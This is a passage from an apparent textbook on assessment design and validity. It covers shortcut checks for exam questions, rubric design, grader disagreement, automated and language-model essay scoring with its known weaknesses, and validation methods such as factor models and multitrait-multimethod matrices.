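Since then, the College Board has changed the format, which removed the shared clues. According to Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues (2026) in *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?*, the paper test had nine passages of 400 to 750 words with several questions each, while the digital test has 54 passages of 25 to 150 words with one question each. The College Board made the change to suit adaptive testing on digital devices, not to stop guessing, and Patterson and colleagues did not test students without the passages. They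 found that scores correlated at 0.87 for nearly 90,000 students who took both versions, compared with 0.89 for students who took the paper version twice. The two formats therefore rank students in much the same way. But a shared irrelevant skill could produce the same agreement, so the correlation can't show how much of either score depends on understanding the passage. An exam with no passage over 150 words also gives colleges no direct evidence of whether students can follow an argument over several pages.

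Careful question writing can make it much harder to answer correctly without reading, and it doesn't require shorter passages. In *STARC* (2020), people who had not seen the passages answered 39.5% of questions correctly on RACE, a widely used collection of English exam questions with four options each. With the passages, people score about 73%. Random guessing would give 25%, so people without the passages gained 14.5 points over chance, about 30% of the 48 points that readers gained. On OneStopQA, a collection with structured annotations that link the answers to the text, people without the passages scored 32.1%. On the questions from *PoTeC*, a German study of eye movements in reading, people who answered online without the texts scored close to 25%, and graduates did no better than the rest.

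A designer can even run a rough version of the removal test before recruiting anyone. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, had AI systems answer reading questions without the passages, and calculated for each question how many options remained in play. A value near one means that general knowledge was enough to pick out the answer. People could often answer the same questions without the passage, so a designer can use the system to find suspect questions, then check those with human readers. (Developers of AI benchmarks also use removal tests, to find out whether the AI systems themselves are taking a shortcut.)

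A task can pass the removal test and still have a shortcut if the shortcut is in the material the designer removed. Suppose every sound study in the statistics exam contains the words "by lot". Without the sentences about the groups, people do no better than chance, and the exam looks safe. But with the full text, a student can search for those two words and ignore everything else. To catch this, the teachers have to keep the cue but change the answer it goes with, for example by adding an unsound study in which managers drew names by lot but the analyst left out the half who never attended.

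### Solving physics problems without the physics

Students may be solving physics problems without understanding the concept involved, and a test writer can't check for this by deleting the concept from the page. Physics teachers have instead kept the physical situation and removed the calculation. The Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test that David Hestenes and two colleagues published in 1992, contains questions in everyday language about falling, pushing and colliding objects. Its wrong options are beliefs that students commonly hold. For instance, many students think that when a truck hits a small car, the truck pushes harder on the car than the car does on the truck. By Newton's third law the two forces are equal, but students who believe otherwise may have used the law correctly in homework.

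Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, noticed that his own students could do textbook problems but struggled with questions of this kind. He then put two questions about electric circuits into one exam. The conventional one asked students to calculate currents and voltages, and the other asked what would happen to some light bulbs when someone closed a switch. Most physicists would find the bulb question easier, but many of the students did better on the calculation. Students can do the calculation by following a standard recipe, writing an equation for each loop of the circuit and solving the set, without having to picture what the current is doing.

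Kim and Pak reported in 2002 that Korean students who had worked through very large numbers of textbook problems still had many of the usual difficulties with mechanics, and that those who had solved more problems understood the concepts little better. The group was small and had all practised heavily, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much a beginner learns from the first few problems. It does suggest that a teacher cannot infer understanding from the amount of successful practice, as Benny's teacher mistakenly did.

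Whether a qualitative question or a calculation better tests understanding depends partly on what students have practiced. Mazur's students had spent far more time on circuit calculations than on questions about bulbs. If he had drilled them on bulbs and switches instead, they could have learned a procedure for answering those questions, and an unfamiliar calculation might then have been the better test of whether they understood circuits.

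### Practice changes what a task requires

How much thinking a task requires depends on the student as well as the task. A student who sees the cashier study for the first time has to work out who would sign up for the course. One who discussed it in a seminar last week only has to remember the answer, "the people who were leaving anyway". Their answers may match word for word, so the teachers may not be able to tell from the question and answers which student did the work.

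The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of students without the competence get the question right if they have never seen it, and 90% do if they have. In a class where none of these students has seen it, the false-pass rate is 20%. In a class where half of them have, it is 55%. Teachers could test the question thoroughly in the first class and still be wrong about how well it works in the second.

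No fixed task can rule out every way of avoiding the intended work, because a student can learn any answer that examiners will accept in advance of the test. New tasks delay the problem, but students who have worked through 30 old summaries may notice that the examiners keep using the same six flaws, and learn to check for each one.

Recognising a familiar problem from memory may not be a shortcut. An experienced reviewer who has seen dozens of studies comparing volunteers with everyone else can spot the trouble with the next one at a glance. The statistics teachers would be delighted if their students habitually asked how people came to be in each group, even without much thought. They want to rule out a memory that works only on the exam. Remembering that "the cashiers were leaving anyway" is useless for a study of vitamins, whereas remembering that "people who choose a treatment may differ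 from those who don't" helps with both studies.

So a designer should consider how widely students can apply what they remember, rather than try to separate reasoning from memory. The teachers' claim about what students have learned determines how widely they must be able to apply it. If the exams varied as widely as the studies that the claim covers, a student who learned a method for passing all of them would have learned what the claim describes, whether the method relied on reasoning or memory. Real exams vary less, because a few people write them in a limited time. Students can therefore learn the examiners' habits instead of the subject, especially if their teachers are under pressure to coach them.

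A designer can only say that a task requires the intended work from people with a certain background. With each summary, the teachers should keep a note of which studies the students had already discussed and which flaws they had practised identifying. A colleague at another university who borrows the exam will need both the note and the answer key.

### Novelty, variation and follow-up questions

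Using new material is the most direct remedy, and the statistics teachers can hardly avoid it, because their claim is about unfamiliar studies. But each new summary works only once, because students soon share it. Trying it out on a large group first would also spoil it, so the teachers know less about its difficulty than they would about an old one's. And the more unusual the setting they choose, the more they risk testing something else. A study of crop insurance will be new to everyone, but a student from a farming family may see at once who buys it.

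Variation means changing the features that matter while holding the rest constant, as with the two versions of the cashier study. It works best against students who apply a fixed rule. A student who rejects every causal claim gets one of the two versions right, but earns no credit if teachers require both answers to be right. This requirement also lowers the success rate of a student who tosses a coin from 50% to 25%. However, it lowers the success rate of competent students too. Someone who is right 90% of the time on each version, with independent errors, gets both right only 81% of the time.

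The teachers also have to keep the versions apart. If both are on the same page, the one sentence that differs will show students where to look. They could set the versions a week apart, or give each version to a random half of the class. With random halves, they can't tell which students noticed the difference, but they can tell whether the class as a whole did. If 70% of each half answer "not supported", most of the students are not responding to the design.

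Follow-up questions are most useful when a student may not have worked out the original answer. After a student judges the original cashier study, the teacher asks whether the verdict would change if managers had drawn the names by lot, and why. A student who worked out the first answer has already done most of the thinking needed to reply, while one who memorised it or got it from a neighbour has to start from the beginning. However, questioning 120 students for ten minutes each takes 20 hours. Confident speakers may also seem to know more than they do, and a kind examiner may give hints without noticing. If teachers ask the same follow-ups each year, students will learn those too.

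For this course, new summaries should come first, because without them a student can memorise both the twins and the replies to the follow-ups. The teachers can add variation with little extra work, since changing a sentence or two is quicker than inventing a study. They can't question everyone, so they might keep follow-ups for students within one mark of the pass mark, where a wrong decision is most likely. That would miss anyone who got a high score by copying, so they should also question a few high scorers chosen at random.

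## Grading written work

The statistics teachers chose written answers because they claim that students can name a rival explanation without seeing a list. A multiple-choice exam can be marked with a key, but someone has to read and judge these 120 scripts. The grader's mark is a proxy for the quality of the text, which is itself a proxy for the student's competence. A student who reasons well can lose marks by writing obscurely, and one who writes a clear answer can lose them because the grader dislikes short sentences.

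### How far graders disagree

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), 53 distinguished readers each graded 300 papers by college freshmen, choosing from nine grades. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven of the nine grades, and no paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between readers was only 0.31.

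More than half of the variation in grades came from chance or from the preferences of individual readers. In the rest, the researchers found a substantial core of agreement about which papers were good, along with five "schools of thought". Broadly, each school cared most about one of ideas, organisation, wording, correctness or personal flavour. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the schools did not simply follow the professions.

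Diederich and colleagues wanted to see how educated people grade when nobody controls the grading, so their figures don't describe trained examiners. In a later study of the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, ETS found correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 between human graders. Training probably accounts for much of the difference. But training can produce agreement by bringing every grader into the same school of thought, and the marks then leave out whatever the other schools value.

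Adding graders increases reliability, as lengthening a test does. If the scores of any two graders correlate at 0.31, the average of nine graders' scores has a reliability of about 0.80, but it still reflects any taste that all nine share.

### Three ways to grade an essay

In holistic scoring, a grader reads the essay once and gives it one overall mark, often with sample essays at each level for guidance. With an analytic rubric, the grader marks the essay separately on several written criteria and adds up the marks. In comparative judgement, a judge repeatedly picks the better of two essays, and a computer turns many such choices into a scale. In a common model, essay A beats essay B with probability e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b)), where a and b are their places on the scale, so an essay one unit ahead would win about 73% of the time.

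The times below are invented, for 120 half-page answers and one grader per decision.

| Method | Time needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic scoring | 6 hours, at 3 minutes an answer | A first impression decides the mark, and nobody can tell the student why |
| Analytic rubric | 12 hours, at 6 minutes an answer | The criteria omit something important, or reward what is easy to see |
| Comparative judgement | 30 hours, at 3 minutes a pair, with each answer in ten pairs | Judges who all like fluent prose produce a very consistent scale of fluency |

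Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*, describes the usual complaint about holistic scoring, that graders read hastily and let their first impressions determine the score. A rubric slows them down, but it can't list everything they value. *Textual Criteria* reports that people who judged students' writing at one American university named 89 kinds of criteria, only 46 of which concerned the text itself.

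A four-line rubric would lose most of these 89 criteria. That is a serious loss if the claim is about good writing in general. Comparative judgement then has an advantage, because judges can recognise quality without defining it. An analytic rubric suits the statistics teachers better, because their claim is narrow enough to write down and most of those criteria would be irrelevant to it. They also need a pass mark, which a ranking supplies only if it includes answers they have already agreed deserve a bare pass.

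### A rubric for the statistics exam

The teachers' first draft gives one mark for each of three criteria, and the summary counts as a success only if the student earns all three.

| Criterion | The student earns the mark by |
|---|---|
| Verdict | saying correctly whether the design supports the author's claim |
| Groups | saying how people came to be in each group |
| Reasoning | explaining the reasoning clearly, with appropriate statistical terms |

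They try it on two invented answers about the supermarket cashiers who volunteered for a course and then left the company less often:

> **Answer A:** The claim is not supported. Participants self-selected into the treatment group, so selection bias and confounding variables threaten the study's internal validity, and correlation does not imply causation.
>
> **Answer B:** No. People chose whether to go, and you wouldn't bother if you were already planning to quit. So the ones on the course were going to stay anyway.

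Answer A earns three marks. Answer B earns two because it contains no statistical terms, even though only its writer explained what went wrong at this supermarket. A student can meet the third criterion by only appearing to reason about the study, since the second sentence of answer A would fit any study in which people chose their own group.

The repaired criterion gives the mark for "saying how the difference between the groups could have produced this result even if the treatment did nothing or, if the study is sound, which rival explanation the design rules out". Answer A now earns two marks and answer B three. The teachers can test other criteria the same way, by pasting a sentence that earned a mark into an answer about a different study. If the sentence would earn the mark there too, the criterion is probably too general.

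The repair makes grading harder. A grader can easily spot the words "selection bias" but has to judge whether an explanation is plausible, and two graders may disagree. The teachers should write down the explanations they expect and tell graders to credit any other that meets the criterion. Otherwise a correct answer could lose marks for not matching the key, as Benny's did. Before the real grading starts, the graders can also mark the same 20 answers separately and compare results. Differences often come from the wording of the rubric.

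### Could multiple-choice questions replace the essay?

Essays are expensive to grade and graders disagree about them, so American testing researchers have long asked whether tests need essays. In an indirect test of writing, students instead find errors in sentences or choose the best revision of a paragraph. In *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, Huddleston (1952) concluded that the measurable "ability to write" was no more than verbal ability. She could not show that essays, objective questions or revision exercises measured any other factor.

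The best-known defence of indirect tests is *The measurement of writing ability* (Godshalk, Swineford and Coffman, 1966). It compared students' multiple-choice scores with the combined marks of several readers on several essays, a much more reliable measure of writing ability than one reader's mark on one essay. The multiple-choice items predicted the combined marks well.

A single reader's grade is a poor predictor of how other readers would grade the same work. If readers correlate at 0.31 with one another, one reader's grade correlates only √0.31, or about 0.56, with the average of a very large panel. A multiple-choice test that correlated above 0.56 with that average would give a college a better estimate of the panel's opinion than one reader's grade. Coffman (1966), in *On the Validity of Essay Tests of Achievement*, argued that a correction of this kind can estimate validity, provided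 the tasks are a representative sample of the performance that matters.

*Essays and Multiple-Choice Tests as Predictors of College Freshman GPA* (1991) covers two groups of students, one at state colleges and one applying to highly selective colleges. In both groups, a short essay added essentially nothing to the prediction of first-year grades from school grades, SAT scores and a multiple-choice writing test. An admissions office might reasonably drop the essay because of this result, but we can infer little from it about which test measures writing better, since first-year grades depend on much besides writing.

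The main objection to indirect tests is that they change what is taught. If teachers know that their pupils will face 60 questions about faulty sentences and no essay, they have a good reason to spend the autumn on faulty sentences. The high correlations come from students who learned to write by writing, and the correlations could fall once schools stop teaching that way. The National Council of Teachers of English, an American body, makes a similar complaint in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* about computer scoring, which it says forces teachers to neglect the most important parts of writing instruction for the least important.

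Irrelevant factors can affect essay scores too. *The Assessment of Writing Ability*, a review of the research, reports that essays may sample a wider range of skills, but their scores can also reflect speed under time pressure and even penmanship. Ackerman and Smith (1988), in *A comparison of the information provided by essay, multiple-choice, and free-response writing*, recommend using both kinds of test, which seems sensible where there is money for it. A college that only wants to predict grades can use the cheaper test, but the statistics teachers still need written answers.

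### Scoring essays from measurable features

Automated scoring offers a way to assign essays without having to read them. Ellis Page, who developed the first automated essay scorer in the 1960s, acknowledged the limits of what a computer could measure. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes two terms he coined in 1966. A "trin" is the intrinsic quality of interest, such as a student's choice of words. A "prox" is a measurable feature that should approximate it, such as the proportion of the essay's words that are not on a list of common words.

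Most scorers before the recent language models worked on this principle. The developers collect essays that people have already graded, and a program measures a set of features in each one. It then finds the weights that bring a sum such as the following closest to the human marks:

score = w₀ + w₁ × (rate of grammatical errors) + w₂ × (average word length) + w₃ × (number of paragraphs) + …

A feature earns its weight because it tends to accompany high marks, whether or not it makes an essay better.

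E-rater, which ETS introduced into GRE scoring in 2008, scored essays on 11 features. Nine concerned the quality of the writing and two concerned content, which e-rater measured only by comparing an essay's vocabulary with that of high- and low-scoring essays on the same topic. Leaving out the content features only slightly lowered the correlation between e-rater's scores and a human reader's, from 0.79 to 0.76 on one GRE task and from 0.80 to 0.79 on the other. ETS concluded that the human readers had given content little weight, but that doesn't quite follow from the small drop. Students who argue well also tend to spell well, so a scorer could predict a mark for argument from the spelling. Two vocabulary features are also a limited measure of content.

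Length is the most notorious proxy for writing quality. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, acknowledge that scoring models often rely on it, and explain that people who write well in a timed test tend to write more, so human marks rise with length too. Length becomes misleading when students learn this and pad their essays. According to Perelman, e-rater measured organisation by the number of discourse elements in an essay, roughly its paragraphs, and development by their average length, so padding could raise both. ETS's own research found that e-rater tended to overvalue long essays.

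### Attempts to fool e-rater

For *Stumping e-rater* (2001), Donald Powers and colleagues at ETS invited people to trick an early version of the program. The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists. The researchers told them how e-rater worked and asked for some essays that it would score too high and others that it would score too low. Two trained readers also graded the essays, without knowing what each writer intended.

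Writers tried to trick a program that scores essays. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, 20 of them by at least one point on a six-point scale. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Other writers used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences in essays with faulty logic or no clear point. Writers found it harder to make the program score too low, and succeeded in 10 of 24 attempts.

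The same researchers had tested e-rater on ordinary essays. About 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote two each, and e-rater came within one point of a human reader 93% of the time. On the trick essays it did so only about 65% of the time, while the two human readers came within a point of each other 92% of the time. E-rater's high agreement with human readers on ordinary essays had not shown how it would perform when people wrote only to get a high score.

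In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into pages of grammatical nonsense. One essay begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." Perelman submitted 38 of its essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000.

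In response, Cahill and colleagues at ETS built a detector that separated BABEL essays from genuine ones without error in their tests. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real exam responses, and human graders had already given those the lowest mark or declared them unscorable. Cahill and colleagues also cite an ETS experiment in which replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones left 80 to 90% of the scores unchanged.

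Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem nobody has, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Cahill and colleagues agree that no student is likely to write such nonsense. The two sides dispute how much BABEL shows about ordinary essays. It proves that an essay needed no meaning to get a 6 from the scorer on the practice site, but not how many marks a coached student could gain by padding and memorising long words. The experiment with 5% of the words tests only a mild form of coaching. Perelman also points out that the newer version of e-rater still gave many BABEL essays middling or high scores, even though the detector flagged them.

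ETS's strongest answer is that humans decide every GRE essay mark and e-rater only checks them. A human grades each essay, and if e-rater's score agrees, the human's mark stands. If not, a second human grades the essay, and ETS averages the two human marks. ETS adopted this arrangement partly because e-rater scored essays by examinees from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human graders did. The arrangement protects against tricks that raise only e-rater's score, but a long, fluent essay that also impresses the human grader gets no second reading.

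### Language models as graders

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can process a whole answer along with the rubric, rather than depending on a short list of features chosen in advance. A teacher can use one without first collecting hundreds of graded essays. Ravindran and Choi (2025), both at ETS, write that scorers built on such models agree with human graders substantially better than older scorers do, but that researchers still poorly understand how the new scorers handle essays written to inflate the score.

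Results from AI grading vary widely. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. In one, GPT-4 was consistent with itself on 300 university placement essays, but its scores correlated only moderately with human scores. In the other, GPT-3.5, after extra training on the task, gave the same mark as the human grader 78.3% of the time, though it tended to overrate weaker essays.

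In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real coursework and exam answers. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, without showing the models any marked examples. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best version for each model, and measured agreement with human marks on the rest. Their main measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large disagreements much more than small ones.

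The best method's agreement with human marks was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. On the same measure, GPT-5.4 ranked first of the three models at Cambridge and last at Manchester Metropolitan. Relying on the Cambridge figure would therefore have badly misled the other two universities about grading their own students' work. The instructions that worked best for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric, so it is doubtful whether agreement with human marks shows that a model has applied the stated criteria.

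Human marks are an imperfect standard too, because markers disagree with each other. Published correlations between pairs of markers on compulsory courses in British psychology degrees range from 0.47 to 0.93. At Cambridge, the strongest model's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.67, which is within that range. At the other two universities, the models' correlations were near or below 0.47.

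All three models pushed marks towards the middle, too high for the weakest work and too low for the strongest. Averaging the models didn't remove the error, because they shared it. The error matters even when a model ranks students perfectly. If a model halved every mark's distance from 62, its marks would have a correlation of exactly 1 with the true marks, but it would give 49 to a student who deserves 36 and 68 to a student who deserves 74. The first student would pass, since the usual British pass mark is 40, and the second would miss a first-class mark. Some of the effect would appear even with a perfect grader, because the assignments with the lowest human marks include some whose markers were too harsh, and a perfect grader would mark those higher.

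A consistent error like this is fairly easy to correct. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.6 for the strongest open models on holistic tasks. It recommends estimating a model's bias from a small set of human-graded essays and adjusting its scores. In the imaginary case, the university would only have to double each mark's distance from 62.

No such adjustment helps if the model gives marks for the wrong thing. Corsi and colleagues found that machine marks depended more strongly than human marks on linguistic features. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, the models were unusually strict about mechanics such as spelling, perhaps because they had no information about who the writers were and applied the standard of an ideal native speaker. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this more directly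 by having two open models grade answers reworded in informal or non-native English. The rewording hardly affected marks in mathematics, where both models gave nearly everyone full marks, but it consistently lowered essay marks.

An English teacher may want to mark down "u gotta" in a formal essay. In the statistics exam, the same penalty would lower the mark for answer B, even though its writer understood the cashier study.

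### What agreement with human graders can show

Agreement with competent graders is useful evidence, because a scorer whose marks are unrelated to theirs is probably not measuring what they measure. But as Corsi and colleagues point out, two assessors can give the same mark based on entirely different evidence. Among uncoached students, good reasoning and polished prose usually occur together, so a grader who notices only the polish will often agree with one who follows the reasoning.

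One way around this problem is to compare both kinds of mark with something outside the test. In the GRE study of 1,700 students, trained readers also graded writing that the students had done for their courses. Those grades correlated at 0.24 with e-rater's scores on the test essays, 0.31 with one human reader's and 0.38 with two readers' combined. Adding e-rater to one human reader raised the correlation to 0.33, a smaller gain than adding a second reader. These figures are for an early scorer and may not hold for a language model.

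The statistics teachers can run an easier check on their own exam. They write ten pairs of answers like A and B, in which one answer is polished but empty and the other is plain but correct, and mix them in with the real scripts. If a grader, human or machine, regularly gives the polished answer the higher mark, high agreement on the other scripts is no reason to trust that grader's marks. If a language model passes, the teachers could still begin as ETS did, by having a teacher mark every answer and a second teacher mark those where the model disagrees with the first. This saves less time than letting the model grade alone, but if students later find a phrase that the model overrates, the phrase can't raise their marks unless a teacher overrates it too.

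## Testing whether scores mean what is claimed

The statistics teachers can use the planted pairs of answers to find out whether their graders reward reasoning or polish. But even with perfect grading, they wouldn't know whether the exam covers what they claim, or whether slow readers fail it because of the reading. They can look for such faults with six checks. They would do well to start with the checks that need only a draft of the exam and a few willing people, since a summary is much easier to fix before 120 students have taken the exam. Experiments take more work but give the strongest evidence.

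### Expert review and think-aloud interviews

The teachers first give the twelve summaries to colleagues who did not write them. Each colleague sorts the summaries into the twelve combinations of study design and subject area, and notes what a student has to work out in each summary. The set has a problem if five summaries land in "observational studies in health" and none in "experiments in economics", and a worse one if two experienced colleagues disagree with the answer key about whether a study is sound. WestEd's *Framework for Collecting Evidence for Test Validation* (2020) describes a separate review for bias, in which people who know a group of examinees well, and often belong to it, look for content that unfairly helps or hinders that group.

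Experts are less good at guessing what students will find difficult. *Evaluating student's ability to assess treatment claims* (Hinneburg, Gasteiger-Klicpera and colleagues, 2023) adapted the Claim Evaluation Tools, a bank of multiple-choice questions on whether to believe claims about medical treatments, for secondary pupils in Germany and Austria. Five teachers who read the questions suspected that pupils might not know words such as "study" and "conventional". The six pupils interviewed knew all the words but needed more time than the researchers had planned.

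Those pupils took part in think-aloud interviews, in which people voice their thoughts as they work on a task. The interviewer mainly wants to catch right answers reached in the wrong way. For example, in the sound version of the cashier study, managers drew the names for the course by lot. A student might say, "They picked people at random, so the sample represents all cashiers, so the claim is supported." The verdict is right, but the student has confused random sampling, which lets a researcher generalise to a population, with random assignment to groups, which supports a causal claim. Fry reports in *Students’ Conceptual Understanding of the Relationship Between Study Design and Conclusions* that students on introductory courses sometimes confuse the two.

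Interviews can show that a whole exam fails to measure what it is meant to. Smith (2014), in *Assessments of historical thinking*, listened to high school students answering multiple-choice questions from the American national history exam for twelfth grade. The examiners had designed these questions to measure historical analysis and interpretation, but students answered them by recalling facts, using their reading comprehension and relying on test-taking tactics. *Cognitive Validity* (2017), an article about the same exam, used interviews with 27 accomplished students, who could presumably have thought historically if the questions had required it. Smith also tried short written tasks, which mostly drew out the intended thinking. Multiple-choice versions of the same tasks drew out some of it, along with irrelevant reasoning.

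A handful of interviews can easily miss a shortcut. If one student in ten uses it, there is a 53% chance that none of six interviewees will, and a 12% chance that none of twenty will. Students may also reason more carefully when someone is listening than they would in an exam.

### Internal structure

Once a few hundred students have taken the exam, the teachers can check whether scores on different summaries are related in the way their claim implies. The usual tool is a latent factor model. It treats each score as partly the product of a quality that nobody observes directly, the factor, and partly the product of everything else:

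score on summary i = λᵢ × F + eᵢ

F is the student's standing on the factor, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly that summary depends on it, and eᵢ is the rest. If we express the scores and the factor in standard deviations from their averages, the model predicts that any two summaries correlate at the product of their loadings. Three summaries with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should therefore correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. If the last two actually correlate at 0.70, they must share something besides F. Perhaps both describe drug trials, and the nursing students in the class do well on both. (Researchers also fit such models to AI systems' scores on benchmarks.)

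When answers are simply right or wrong, the model predicts a probability instead:

P(right) = e^(α(θ − δ)) / (1 + e^(α(θ − δ)))

This is the curve used earlier for comparing essays, with the student's ability θ and the question's difficulty δ in place of the two essays. The discrimination, α, measures how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones. A student whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance of success if α is 2, but only a 58% chance if it is 0.33.

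Which result is bad depends on what the teachers intend to report. If they give one overall mark, they should worry when the summaries split into two weakly related groups. If they give separate marks for experiments and observational studies, they should worry when the two factors correlate almost perfectly, because the second mark then adds almost no information.

Good fit does not show what a model's factor measures. If graders rewarded fluent prose on every summary, a single-factor model might fit the scores very well, but the factor would reflect fluency, and the teachers would be wrong to call it "causal judgement".

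The teachers should also look for differential item functioning, which means that equally able people from different groups have different chances of getting a question right. Since nobody can observe ability directly, the teachers compare students who have similar scores on the other eleven summaries. Here are invented results for a summary about crop insurance:

| Score on the other eleven summaries | Students from farming families who get it right | Other students who get it right |
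|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 50% | 30% |
| 6–8 | 75% | 55% |
| 9–11 | 90% | 80% |

At every level of skill in judging studies, students from farming families do better on the question than other students, so knowing who buys crop insurance probably helps them answer it. A difference in the two groups' overall pass rates would not show this, because one group might be better at judging studies.

A serious weakness of this check is that it can miss bias affecting every question, because it uses the rest of the exam to measure ability. If dense English lowers second-language speakers' marks on all twelve summaries, the teachers will match them with weaker native speakers and may find no difference on any single question. The check can also raise false alarms. With twelve independent tests, one per question, at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%.

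### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Having looked only at the exam itself so far, the teachers now compare its scores with other measures, some that should agree with them and some that should not. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that both kinds of comparison are necessary. Every test combines a trait, their word for what the tester wants to measure, with a method, and people's scores can differ because of either. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

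Suppose the teachers measure causal judgement and verbal fluency, each by an essay and by an oral exam. The correlations below are invented, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Judgement, essay | Fluency, essay | Judgement, oral | Fluency, oral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, essay | (0.90) | | | |
| Fluency, essay | 0.65 | (0.90) | | |
| Judgement, oral | 0.35 | 0.10 | (0.90) | |
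| Fluency, oral | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a matrix. First, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero, and 0.35 is a tolerable start. Second, that correlation should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods, which are only 0.10 here. Third, it should preferably also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but those are much higher, at 0.65. Fourth, the traits should correlate with one another in the same pattern across methods, which the teachers could check only by adding a third trait.

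We can estimate how much of each score comes from the method if we assume that all four scores combine uncorrelated trait, method and error parts in the same proportions, and that essays and oral exams share no method effects. Two judgement scores from different methods then share only judgement, so judgement accounts for 35% of the variance. Judgement and fluency correlate at 0.10 across methods because the abilities are slightly related. Within one method they correlate at 0.65, so the method must add the other 0.55. The scores therefore depend more on the method (55%) than on the competence (35%), and the remaining 10% is random error. Examiners could produce this pattern by marking everything generously for students they like.

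In real data, measures of different traits can agree more closely than two measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske cite 1934 data on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

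A test can also fail by correlating too highly with something it is supposed to differ from. In 1936 Robert L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence whose parts included remembering faces, understanding jokes and recognising people's moods. These parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a general mental test that used different kinds of task. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data gave no evidence that social intelligence is a separate quality.

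Researchers later built factor models that estimate trait and method effects directly. Marsh and colleagues, in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that these models often fail to reach a solution and that researchers don't agree on how to specify them. A teacher with two examiners and a spreadsheet can still learn a lot from the original table.

### Correcting for unreliability

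A low correlation between two measures may mean only that both are noisy. If the statistics exam correlates at 0.42 with a project on causal claims, and their reliabilities are 0.70 and 0.60, the standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.42 / √(0.70 × 0.60) = 0.42 / 0.648 ≈ 0.65

This estimates how strongly the two would correlate if neither contained random error.

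In the schoolchildren's data, the word-association test had reliabilities of only 0.28 to 0.42. Applying the same correction raises the correlations between ratings and test scores for the same trait from 0.10–0.16 to about 0.18–0.28. These are still very low, so unreliability was not the main problem.

The correction misleads when the errors in the two measures are related. If one grader marks both the exam and the project on the same afternoon, her mood affects both marks and raises the 0.42, and the correction then magnifies the mistake. The correction also misleads when the reliability estimates are too low. With reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, the same calculation gives 1.12, an impossible correlation. The result is also very uncertain in a small class. With 50 students, the 95% confidence interval around 0.42 runs from about 0.16 to 0.63, which becomes 0.25 to 0.96 after correction,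 even if we know the reliabilities exactly.

The correction removes only random error. If fluent English raises scores on both measures, the corrected figure still includes the effect of fluency. The teachers also shouldn't use 0.65 to describe how well the exam works in practice, because they admit students using actual scores, which include random error.

### Group comparisons and prediction

If the exam measures causal judgement, lecturers in research methods should do much better than new students. If they don't, the exam has a serious problem. But a large gap could also arise because lecturers read faster and have taken more exams. Adding lecturers in English literature makes the comparison more useful, because they read and write as well as the methods lecturers but have no training in judging studies. If the literature lecturers score nearly as high as the methods lecturers, the exam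 mostly measures literacy.

The developers of the Claim Evaluation Tools made comparisons of this kind in Uganda. According to *Does the use of the Informed Healthcare Choices (IHC) primary school resources*, the plan for a trial described below, more than 1,000 people answered the questions, including children who had tried pilot lessons on treatment claims, children who had not, and adults with varying knowledge of the subject. Children who had taken the pilot lessons scored higher than the other children. The questions had a reliability of 0.81 in this sample, which ranged from primary pupils to well-informed adults. Reliability within a single class would probably be lower, because the pupils would differ less from one another.

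For the last of the six checks, the teachers wait a year and compare exam scores with marks in research methods. The result would be bad if exam scores predicted nothing, or nothing beyond what school grades already predict. But a correlation near zero can also come from restriction of range, when the people in the comparison differ less from one another than the people the claim is about. Suppose the department runs an experiment in which eight students go straight into research methods whatever their exam score. The pass mark is nine out of twelve, and the marks are invented.

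| Student | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Research methods mark | 60 | 50 | 65 | 55 | 80 | 70 | 85 | 75 |

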